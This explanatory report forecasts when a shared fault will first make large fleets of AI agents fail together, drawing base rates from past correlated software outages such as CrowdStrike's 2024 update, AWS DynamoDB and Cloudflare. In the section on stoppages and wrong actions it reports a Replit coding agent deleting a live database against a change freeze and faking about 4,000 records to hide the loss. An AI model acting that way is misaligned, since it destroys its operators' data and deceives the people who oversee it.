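# How well past shared-software failures predict the first large failure of AI agent fleets

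## What is being forecast, and the terms needed to forecast it

A correlated software failure happens when many systems fail in the same short period because they share a faulty component, update or service. The best-known case is the update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which disabled computers at thousands of organisations within hours. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves, can fail in the same way because many of them run on the same few models. Companies are giving these agents a growing share of their work. The aim is to forecast when one fault will first make a large number of deployed AI agents fail together, and how much damage it will do.

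AI agents are too new to have much of a failure record. Ordinary shared software has decades of recorded failures, so the obvious way to forecast the first large failure of an agent fleet is to look at how often those failures happened and how much damage they did. Whether this method is sound depends heavily on definitions. Forecasters who define "agents", "large" or "similar past cases" slightly differently can arrive at very different dates for that first failure.

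### Agents and fleets

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each one. A coding agent told to fix a bug reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until the tests pass. A customer-service agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, plans a route and steers through traffic to the passenger's destination.

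Not everyone would count a robotaxi as an agent. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers could cover agents, restrict the term to systems that run on large language models, take instructions in ordinary language, form plans and act on them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, also reserve "agentic AI" for general-purpose systems that run on language models. They treat self-driving vehicles as the obvious example of full autonomy, which they define as AI making decisions and carrying them out without human approval. By contrast, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates a Waymo robotaxi on the same scales as the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The robotaxi is rated medium for generality, because it can only drive, and high for the complexity of its goals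 and its effect on the world.

The wider definition suits this forecast better. A shared fault in agents is dangerous because no person checks the action before it happens, and that is as true of a self-driving car as of a program that moves money. The wider definition also lets the forecast use evidence from robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan, which have already had a mass stoppage. However, it makes the group more mixed, since some agents are two-tonne cars owned by one company and others are processes on rented servers.

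An agent fleet is many agents running at once on the same model, software or control service, regardless of who owns or uses them. Five hundred robotaxis that take orders from one dispatch service are a fleet, and so are the coding agents of five thousand unrelated companies if they all call the same model. An agent can belong to several fleets, because it may share its model with one set of agents and its cloud host with another.

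Many-customer fleets are probably very large already. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that nearly all rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and expect a defect at any one of them to affect thousands of insured companies at once. Estimating damage would require the number of agents running at a given moment, which neither figure provides.

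How far a fault spreads depends on where it enters the supply chain. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it for a particular purpose, and a user uses it. A user, such as a bank, that misconfigures its agents harms its own operations and customers. A bad update from a deployer can reach every customer of the deployer's product, and one from a developer can reach the customers of every product that uses the model.

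### Stoppages and wrong actions

In a stoppage, agents or programs stop working, as happened with CrowdStrike's update, whereas in a wrong action they keep running and do harmful or mistaken things. Trout and colleagues give two examples of wrong actions. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite orders to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover the loss. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour, though the chatbot barely qualifies as an agent because it did little besides answer questions. In both cases only one system went wrong. A correlated failure would need the same fault to produce the same behaviour in many copies at about the same time.

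The distinction between stoppages and wrong actions matters most when estimating losses. People notice a stoppage quickly, and the loss grows roughly with its length. Wrong actions can continue until somebody spots them, and the operator must then find each one and try to reverse it, for example by restoring a deleted database from a backup if one exists. Some actions, such as a payment to a stranger, may be impossible to reverse.

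Ordinary software can take a wrong action and stop working in the same incident. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages that made headlines between 12 and 17 November 2026, including one at Workday, whose software runs payroll and personnel records for employers. Services at Workday's disaster recovery site wrote to the live databases when they should not have, which left the data inconsistent. Payroll and timekeeping then went offline as a result.

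### Three thresholds for "large"

The question of when the first large failure will come has no answer until somebody says how large. Take another entry on Hochstein's list. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported elevated errors on its chat site, on the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, and on its coding agent, Claude Code. A person who counts any interruption of agents at many companies could reasonably hold that the first large failure is already in the past. Somebody waiting for losses on the scale of CrowdStrike's would not count it at all. Three thresholds separate these readings:

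- **Operator-level event:** one fault makes at least 100 agents of a single operator stop or act wrongly together.
- **Multi-organisation event:** one fault disrupts agents at 100 or more organisations for at least an hour.
- **Billion-dollar event:** one fault in an agent fleet causes at least $1 billion in direct loss, which means the lost revenue and added expense of the affected organisations, before wider economic effects.

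These thresholds measure agents, organisations and money separately, so a failure can pass one without passing the others. A trading firm whose agents all place the same disastrous order could pass the operator-level and billion-dollar thresholds without a second organisation's agents failing. A failure at a hundred small firms with one agent each could pass only the multi-organisation threshold. For losses to reach $1 billion, each organisation would have to lose an average of $10 million if 100 were affected, or $100,000 if 10,000 were. A failure that disrupts only 100 organisations for an hour will therefore almost never be a billion-dollar event.

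The cut-offs, such as 100 agents, are arbitrary round numbers. The operator-level threshold will probably become too low as each firm runs more agents, because ordinary glitches will then exceed it.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 took down its AI assistant, Copilot, along with its email and meeting software. Microsoft stated that AI and agents had not caused it. If such an outage also disrupts agents at 100 organisations for an hour, it counts as a multi-organisation event, wherever the fault began. It counts as a billion-dollar event only if the fault lies in the fleet itself, in its model, software or control service. Otherwise the cost of losing email would be counted as a cost of AI agents.

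### Base rates and the outside view

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. The base rate is how often the event has occurred in that class, per year or per unit of use. The argument for starting from base rates goes back to Kahneman and Tversky (1977). *Intuitive Prediction* distinguishes singular information about the particular case, such as a new novel's plot and its author's style, from distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky recommend an "external approach", now better known as the outside view, in which the forecaster treats the problem as one of many and looks first at how the others turned out.

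Kahneman had learned this from experience. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story of a team he belonged to in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in the field, then thought back to comparable teams and realised that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

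The outside view does not oblige anyone to throw singular information away. Kahneman and Tversky give a rule for mixing the two. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Suppose also that, shown two manuscripts, the publisher can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they convert the 80% into a score that is zero for pure chance and one for perfect foresight: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps that fraction of the distance from the average:

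4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

With a score of zero, the forecast would be 4,000. Nobody has a track record of predicting failures of agent fleets, so nobody can show that their score is much above zero. That is a good reason to stay close to the base rate, however much a forecaster knows about a particular model, and to give wide ranges. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky review, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the true value typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time.

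Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past cases, works out the spread of their outcomes, and places the new case within that spread. British transport planners adopted it in 2004. Their class for roads held 172 completed projects, far more than anyone will find for large failures of agent fleets.

The outside view faces stronger objections than a small sample. Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss extreme outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky call some forecasts essentially unique, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, because almost no relevant distribution exists. The first large failure of AI agents could be another such case. Their partial remedy is to forecast a quantity that is easier to compare across very different cases,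 such as the percentage by which an invention overran its budget instead of its cost. The equivalent for agents is to count failures per unit of exposure, meaning the amount of activity that a failure could hit, such as agents running or tasks done. A rate per calendar year from 2015 transfers poorly to a technology whose use is growing fast, but a rate per unit of exposure might transfer better.

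### Which past failures count

If a bad update stopped a large fleet of coding agents, the event would be a software failure, a faulty update, an outage at an AI company and an accident with a new technology. Each of these classes has a different base rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem, and counting more carefully within any one class does not solve it. Kahneman and Tversky describe the practical tradeoff. A wide class has plenty of cases, but many are poor matches. Narrowing the class improves the match but leaves few cases, and the new event may fall outside the range of all of them.

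What a forecaster can do is fix a rule before counting, and then check how much the answer moves when the rule changes. Under the inclusion rule for historical cases, a failure counts if it meets three conditions:

1. The affected systems depended on the same component, update or service, and the fault lay there.
2. They began to fail at nearly the same time.
3. The failure hit several organisations, or a whole fleet of one operator.

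The first condition excludes coincidences. The second excludes flaws that cause trouble on one machine at a time over months, and the third excludes a broken server at a single company.

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 easily meets the rule. Outlook and Teams, its email and meeting services, were down for hours. Affected users ranged from banks and governments to county sheriffs and pharmacies, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers* (2026). *Microsoft outage* (Bhuiyan, 2026) names a months-old bug, malfunctioning internal connections and a shortage of server capacity as the causes, and Microsoft executives said that each might have been easy to fix alone. Although this is more than one fault, the case still qualifies because all three problems were inside the one service that the customers shared.

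The week as a whole is the doubtful case. After Microsoft's outage, the Federal Aviation Administration's flooded network halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. Outages followed at Workday, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA), Apple and Marriott. To many people, the outages looked like one event, but US officials denied it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "distinct", with different causes, in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Yet *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the NSA blamed a common pressure, the rush to repair security flaws that AI had found. The evidence for that is thin. Hochstein found explicit reporting of such repair work only for the NSA's outage, and Vasant Dhar, a data scientist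 at New York University, complained to ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything".

Even if the banks are right, the week's outages don't count as a single event under the rule, because they began on different days and no common component had failed. A rush to patch would be a shared reason for many separate changes, each of which could go wrong independently. The forecast should therefore account for the rush by raising the base rate of failures while it lasts.

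How many of the nine outages count depends on the class chosen. The Microsoft, Workday and aviation network outages meet all three conditions. Anthropic's probably does too, though Hochstein could find no account of what went wrong. JPMorgan's and Apple's are arguable, because each fault was inside one company but affected others that relied on it. The other three each disrupted only one organisation, so they do not qualify. The same six days therefore contain nine events if we count all nine reported outages, three to six under the inclusion rule, and one if we count only failures at AI developers. Multiplying any of these counts by 52 would not give a reliable yearly rate, because the week drew attention for being unusual.

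## How one software fault reaches many organisations at once

This report includes a failure only if one fault reached many systems at nearly the same time. Past faults spread in five main ways: a vendor pushed out a bad update, a service that many customers relied on broke, an automatic process generated a bad configuration file, recovery from a small fault set off a larger one, or attackers hid their own code in an update. These categories overlap, but they differ in what could have caught the fault beforehand and how quickly anyone could undo it.

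### A pushed update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches computers for signs of attack. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. Running there is risky because a fault in the kernel brings down the whole machine, not just one program.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, which contain program code and go through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, it sends out small configuration files with rules that describe suspicious behaviour. These files contain no code, so CrowdStrike can release them much faster. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads the rules and compares them with activity on the machine.

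CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company released a sensor version with a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never looked up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which did not have a wildcard in that field. The interpreter looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read, which crashed Windows.

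Several layers of tests had missed the mismatch, and their number overstated the protection they gave because most had the same blind spot. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a rule that matched any value. Another program, the Content Validator, checked the new rules before release but passed them because it used the definition with 21 fields. CrowdStrike did not run the new rules through the interpreter itself. It relied on tests from March when it released them, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

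CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC as part of regular operations and reverted it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Because there was no staged rollout, the file reached machines worldwide in those 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to companies that run critical services.

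CrowdStrike corrected the error in little more than an hour, but withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already loaded it. Machines that kept crashing could not stay online long enough to download a correction. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a manual workaround for them, and technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the error.

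A similar failure had occurred fourteen years earlier, on 21 April 2010, when the antivirus company McAfee released a virus definition file that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run, as a virus. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, described computers that restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. Many companies distributed McAfee's definitions with a central management tool, which appears to have spread the bad file faster. The tool could not repair the affected computers that were off the network. One administrator expected to have to walk from computer to computer with a USB stick to fix them.

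AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010) reported that McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. According to a talk by McAfee's chief executive and one of its engineers, reported by 404 Tech Support (2010), a long-serving engineer had altered the environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed it back. The altered environment hid the clash with Windows XP Service Pack 3.

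Other versions of Windows were mostly unaffected, but a Gartner analyst told ITBusiness.ca that Service Pack 3 had about half of the corporate market. McAfee first estimated that the fault had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites US reports that 50,000 PCs at a single multinational restarted repeatedly. Both figures could be right, because a small share of accounts can include some very large companies.

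### A shared service

A fault in a shared service can cut off customers who haven't installed anything. In October 2025 this happened to users of DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. The fault was in how programs find the database. They look up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numeric addresses of servers that can handle the request.

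AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company kept those addresses current. A program called the Planner regularly drew up a new list of servers, or "plan". Three copies of another program, the Enactor, then put the plans into effect. The copies ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that losing one would not stop the updates. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, two of them interfered with each other:

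1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its own old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just gone into force.

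At 11:48 p.m. the directory entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia became empty. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

This kind of fault, in which the result depends on the order in which programs finish, is called a race condition. Ordinary tests rarely catch one, because it appears only when the programs run at certain speeds relative to each other. The outage did not follow from a new release. AWS describes the defect as latent, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone changed the system that night.

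Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the directory entries by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the outage began. The outage lasted fourteen and a half hours because other AWS services depended on DynamoDB, and not all of them recovered by themselves.

The DynamoDB outage also disrupted EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. The program that manages EC2's physical machines holds a temporary lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it. During the outage, these leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to re-establish that some timed out before it finished, which added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines that run the program, and by 5:28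 a.m. customers could start new servers again.

Another backlog then delayed the new servers' network settings. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, run automatic health checks and drop any server that fails. Servers without network settings failed the checks intermittently, and the system began to remove working capacity too. Engineers switched off part of this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and most services were back by 2:20 p.m.

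The failure reached well beyond Amazon. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Some customers had kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions and could still use them. But the regions were not fully independent. For about an hour and a half, many customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not run queries with their usual credentials anywhere in the world, because a defect made every region look up user groups in Northern Virginia. Dependencies like this one are hard to find before a failure exposes them, so it is difficult to estimate in advance how many organisations a fault could reach.

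### An automatically generated configuration file

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages quickly and filtering out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its "features", the traits of a request that it uses to make this estimate. A database query regenerated the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to every machine on its network.

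On 18 November 2025, at 11:05 UTC, engineers began to change the permissions on that database. They wanted finer control over what each user could do (Cloudflare, 2025). The change also let users see a second set of underlying tables. The query selected the columns of a table without specifying which database, so it now returned the same columns more than once. The duplicates made the feature file much longer.

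The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic had a limit of 200 features so that it could reserve memory in advance. When the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. Cloudflare says the file doubled, but that doesn't explain how it exceeded the limit, because doubling the usual 60 or so features would give only about 120.

Cloudflare had treated the file as safe because its own systems produced it. One of the first fixes it promised was to check such files as strictly as it checks data from users. Unlike a configuration file edited by hand, an automatically generated file can change without any engineer knowing. In this case, the engineers were working on database permissions and had no reason to think about bots.

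The network started to fail at 11:20 or 11:28 (Cloudflare gives both times), and an automated test caught the problem at 11:31. Engineers were changing the permissions gradually, so the query produced a good file on some parts of the database and a bad one on others. The network therefore recovered and failed again every few minutes. Because this is unusual for an internal error, staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, happened to go down as well. By 13:37 they had concluded that the feature file was the cause. They stopped the bad version at 14:24 and had a working one in place by 14:30. The remaining problems lasted until 17:06, partly because people who had been unable to log in all tried again at once. The outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including the social network X, according to CyberInsider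 (2025).

Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash on the long file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots would therefore have turned away large numbers of real people. Unlike the stoppages in the newer version, these wrong actions did not show up as error pages.

### A bug that recovery triggers

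In 1990 AT&T carried more than 70% of long-distance calls in the United States, through 114 large computerised switches. It had loaded new software into all of them in December 1989. According to BTW Media, the update was meant to give switches quicker access to a backup signalling network. This attempt to make the network more reliable also introduced a fault, but the code ran through the busy Christmas season without trouble.

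On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, a piece of equipment attached to a New York switch in AT&T's network developed a fault. The switch signalled that it could accept no more calls and reset itself in four to six seconds, which was routine. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reproduces a trade magazine piece in which Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the unusual events that followed.

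Under the old software, a recovered switch sent out a message that it was working, and its neighbours checked this. Under the new software, its first call served as the message, and a neighbour that received the call started to update its records. If a second call arrived within about a hundredth of a second of the first, it could corrupt the neighbour's data, and the neighbour would shut down and reset. When that switch recovered, it too sent out calls, which could shut down its own neighbours in the same way.

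AT&T had given each switch a duplicate signalling processor for emergencies, but the duplicate ran the same code, so another badly timed pair of calls could disable it too. In a student paper, *All Circuits are Busy Now*, Burke (1995) blames a misplaced "break" statement in C. The programmer apparently meant the statement to exit a small inner block of code, but in C it exited a much larger one. The program then skipped a step that set up the incoming message, and it overwrote important data. BTW Media points out that this explanation comes from secondary accounts, and that AT&T's published explanation supports only the part about two closely timed messages.

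Tests before release had missed the fault because it appeared only when real traffic arrived at an unlucky moment. The standard repair procedures also failed, because restarting a switch spread the problem. Engineers stabilised the network by reducing the number of signalling messages, and normal service returned at about 11:30 p.m., nine hours after the trouble began. They removed the faulty update the next day. Customers could have switched to AT&T's competitors, but for the first few hours AT&T's operators refused to give them the necessary numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990).

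Burke estimates that the outage blocked more than 50 million calls, while Sterling, in *Crashing The System*, puts the number at about 70 million. According to AT&T's own figures, which appear in an online digest alongside letters from Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990), the network completed 83 million of 148 million call attempts that day, so 65 million failed. But 25 to 30 million attempts fail on a typical business day, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a busy line, and many people must have dialled the same number repeatedly during the outage. The number of completed calls was about normal for a full business day. Counts of failed requests, which companies often publish after an outage, can therefore exaggerate how much activity was lost.

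### A malicious update

On 27 June 2017 computers at thousands of businesses, most of them in Ukraine, stopped working and displayed a ransom demand. Attackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. They hid a back door in the program's genuine updates and later used it to deliver NotPetya, which scrambled files and the records a computer needs to start.

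NotPetya then copied itself from machine to machine inside each company, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March but many firms had not yet patched. Within hours it spread through office networks from Ukraine to multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Tests of the accounting software would have shown nothing wrong, because the accounting features still worked. Paying the ransom was useless, since the attackers had no practical way to unscramble the files. Companies had to rebuild their systems from any backups NotPetya had not reached. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military.

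NotPetya satisfies the inclusion rule, but it is worth counting attacks separately from accidents, because a combined rate would be hard to apply to either. Accidents should become more common as companies run more software and change it more often, so it makes sense to measure them per unit of exposure. The frequency of attacks depends much more on who wants to cause harm, which a war can change suddenly. Attackers can also choose the time and target that will do the most damage, and they adapt to defences. They can keep malicious code inactive while a vendor tests an update on a few machines and activate it once everyone has the update, whereas an accidental bug would follow that pattern only by chance.

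On the first day, it is often unclear whether a failure is an accident or an attack. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack when the cause was their own faulty file, and AT&T's spokespeople did not at first rule out a virus or sabotage. Classifications should therefore rest on later investigations. Criminals can also exploit an accident. AFP reported that after McAfee's bad update, hackers set up websites that offered a fix but delivered malware.

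### Identical copies, a common trigger and fast spread

In each case, many copies of a component had the same flaw, something triggered it in all of them, and the failure spread before people understood what was happening. In the CrowdStrike failure, one new rule triggered the flaw in sensors on 8.5 million machines. In the AT&T failure, 114 switches ran the same code, and each recovering switch could trigger the flaw in the next by sending it a pair of calls.

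This is why ordinary redundancy gave so little protection. A second copy helps when the copies fail for separate reasons, such as worn-out parts. AT&T's duplicate processors had separate hardware but ran the same software. AWS had three Enactors in different places, but the outage began only because two of them were working on the same record.

The AWS outage fits the pattern least well, because a single directory entry broke. The identical element was on the customers' side, where a vast number of programs looked up the same name. The trigger and the speed do fit, because every program that needed a new connection failed as soon as the entry became empty.

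The phrase "faster than detection" can mislead, because companies usually notice within minutes that something is wrong. Cloudflare's automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors in its timeline, but the main repair came another three hours later. The more important measure is how far the fault spreads before somebody identifies the cause and stops it.

### Staged rollout and rollback

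A staged rollout slows the spread of a fault. The vendor first sends an update to a small group of machines, often called canaries, and waits to see whether they fail. It then sends the update to progressively larger groups and stops at the first sign of trouble. After July 2024, CrowdStrike adopted this procedure for its rule files, with a waiting period between groups, and let customers decide when to accept new files. The idea was not new. In a comment that the SANS Internet Storm Center published after McAfee's failure in 2010, an administrator described sending virus definitions to a small pilot group and then to the rest of the company in tiers, so that "everyone isn't hit at once".

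If CrowdStrike had first sent its July file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, 85,000 machines would have received it. They would have crashed so soon that a short wait before sending it to the rest would have spared the other 99%.

Rarer faults are much harder to catch. If each machine has a probability *p* of failing during the waiting period, and failures are independent, the chance that a pilot group of *n* machines shows at least one failure is

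1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A pilot group of 1,000 machines will almost certainly reveal a fault that crashes half of all machines. The chance of revealing a fault falls to 63% if it affects one machine in 1,000, and to 1% if it affects one in 100,000. These figures assume that the pilot machines resemble the rest, which can easily be untrue, as McAfee's altered test environment shows.

AT&T's bug would probably have passed a staged rollout. It ran in all 114 switches for a month before the conditions that triggered it arose, and few vendors would wait that long before updating the next group. Staging could not have stopped AWS's outage on the night it happened, because no update was going out. CrowdStrike's original mistake, in the February version of the sensor, would also have passed, because nothing used the 21st field until July. Staging would have worked there only if CrowdStrike had also applied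 it to the rule files.

Cloudflare made a similar omission when it introduced a change in permissions gradually but sent the resulting file to its whole network within minutes. The gradual change made diagnosis harder because it made good and bad files alternate. For a staged rollout to protect a company, it has to cover everything that can change how the company's systems behave, including data that no person has edited.

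One good argument against staged rollout is that some updates need to go out quickly. Cloudflare sends out its feature file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and antivirus companies have the same problem. A commenter at the Internet Storm Center asked how large companies could stage virus definitions that arrive several times a day. Even a wait of several minutes would catch most faults that crash machines immediately, with little loss of security. Wrong actions are harder to catch, because a pilot group can appear healthy while it does the wrong thing. Staged rollout should therefore protect AI agents better against stoppages than against wrong actions.

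Rollback, returning to the last version that worked, limits the damage after a fault has spread. Once Cloudflare's engineers knew what to roll back, they needed only six minutes between stopping the bad file and restoring an old one everywhere, because the company controlled all the machines and could still reach them. CrowdStrike also had a good version ready but could not deliver it to computers that kept crashing. Agents that run on a provider's servers are more like Cloudflare's machines in this respect, while robotaxis could need repair one by one.

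Restoring the old version does not undo the damage from the bad one. An earlier McAfee update wrongly removed files from customers' computers, and eWeek's *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos* reports that the company was looking into an "Undelete tool" for customers whose settings had deleted the files outright. Rolling back too early can also cause problems when systems are waiting to reconnect. AWS's long morning of disruption and Cloudflare's flood of logins both followed a successful repair, so companies need to limit returning traffic as well as fix the fault.

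### The cases side by side

Several other failures were similar. Before its 2010 error, McAfee had released another faulty update, which eWeek describes, and its competitor Trend Micro had released a virus definition file that slowed some computers to a standstill. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in the same part of the United States as the October 2025 outage. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports another AWS outage there, four years before the October 2025 one, and both began with DNS errors. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, according to ThousandEyes.

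The American telephone failures of 1991 are a borderline case. Time reports that the supplier, DSC Communications, admitted that flaws in its software had caused them. But the failures were spread over more than a week, so they may not meet the requirement that systems fail at nearly the same time.

The list over-represents large American companies, particularly those that published an explanation after a failure, so counting its entries would give a failure rate that is much too low.

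| Date | Shared component | Systems hit | Duration | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 1990 | Software in AT&T's 114 long-distance switches | About half of AT&T's long-distance calls | 9 hours | Bug that recovery triggers |
| Summer 1991 | DSC Communications' signalling software | Local telephone networks in several US regions | Mostly short, over more than a week | Unclear |
| April 2005 | Trend Micro virus definitions | Customers' PCs, which slowed or locked up | Unclear | Pushed update |
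| March 2006 | McAfee virus definitions | Legitimate files on customers' PCs | Unclear | Pushed update |
| 21 April 2010 | McAfee virus definitions | PCs with Windows XP Service Pack 3, including 50,000 at one company | Corrected file the same day; repair machine by machine | Pushed update |
| 20 September 2015 | AWS DynamoDB, Northern Virginia | DynamoDB customers and other AWS services | Hours | Shared service |
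| 27 June 2017 | M.E.Doc accounting software, then a Windows flaw | Businesses in Ukraine and multinationals with offices there | Days to weeks | Malicious update |
| December 2021 | AWS services, Northern Virginia | Numerous online services | Hours | Shared service |
| 19 July 2024 | CrowdStrike rule file | 8.5 million Windows devices | File live for 78 minutes; about 10 days until 99% of sensors were back | Pushed update |
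| 19–20 October 2025 | Directory entry for AWS DynamoDB, Northern Virginia | AWS customers, including Signal | 14.5 hours | Shared service |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare bot-detection file | Thousands of websites, including X | About 3 hours for most traffic; under 6 in total | Generated configuration file |
| 5 December 2025 | Cloudflare's network | Some of Cloudflare's customers | Under an hour | Pushed update |

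## How often shared-software failures happen

How often shared software fails depends mainly on how large a failure must be to count. Outages that annoy tens of thousands of people happen about once a week. Accidents that disrupt a hundred or more organisations for at least an hour probably happen about twice a year, though nobody keeps an official count.

### Outages that many people notice

Downdetector is a website where people report that an app or online service isn't working. Its parent company, Ookla, calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. Outages this large happen slightly more than once a week on average, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*. Excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's American and British data have become rarer since about 2022.

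This threshold measures how many people complain, which is a poor guide to how many organisations a fault has hit. A failure at one popular consumer app can pass it, while a failure in software that only payroll departments use might not, and one in a classified government network never could. Mark Giles, Ookla's director of research, told Gioino that most outages are "fairly self-contained". Many of the weekly outages would therefore fail the inclusion rule, because they stop only one company's systems.

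### Counts based on public reports

For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues searched the web for outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud, in every month from January 2009 to December 2015. They read the first 30 results of each search and found 597 unplanned outages, an average of about 85 a year, or 2.7 per service. Established services had outages as well as young ones.

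The public reports gave no cause for 355 of the 597 outages. Among the other 242, upgrades were the most common cause, with 54 outages (22%), followed closely by network failures (52) and bugs (51). Gunawi and colleagues report 16% for upgrades because they divide by the total number of causes, and some outages had several. Developers had often tested the upgrades that failed in the full live system. The 22% includes hardware upgrades, and it is uncertain because companies may be more willing to explain some kinds of failure than others.

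Newer figures come from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) count 119 publicly reported outages in 2024 and 122 in 2025. They rate about 14 of the 2024 outages (12%) and 9 of the 2025 outages (7%) as severe. They expect 10 to 20 high-profile outages a year worldwide that cause serious or severe harm. These figures cover all causes, including power cuts, fires and damage to cables, the leading cause of public outages in 2025.

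In the institute's surveys, 53% of the 74 operators who described their system and software outages named software or firmware faults as a common cause, and 51% named mistakes in configuration or in managing changes. Among 59 who had suffered a major outage at an outside provider, 54% named software or configuration errors. Respondents could choose up to three causes, so these percentages are not shares of outages and can't be used to update the 22% directly. They do show that changes to systems remain a leading cause of outages.

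### Failures that reach a hundred organisations

The closest historical equivalent to a multi-organisation event is an accident that meets the inclusion rule and disrupts ordinary systems at 100 or more organisations for at least an hour. Between 1 December 2016 and 30 November 2026, seven of the cases described so far qualify:

- AWS in Northern Virginia, December 2021
- CrowdStrike, July 2024
- AWS's DynamoDB, October 2025
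- Cloudflare, 18 November 2025
- Microsoft 365, November 2026
- The Federal Aviation Administration's network, November 2026
- Workday, November 2026

This count excludes NotPetya because it was an attack, and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage because it lasted less than an hour. It includes Workday's outage on the assumption that at least 100 employers were affected.

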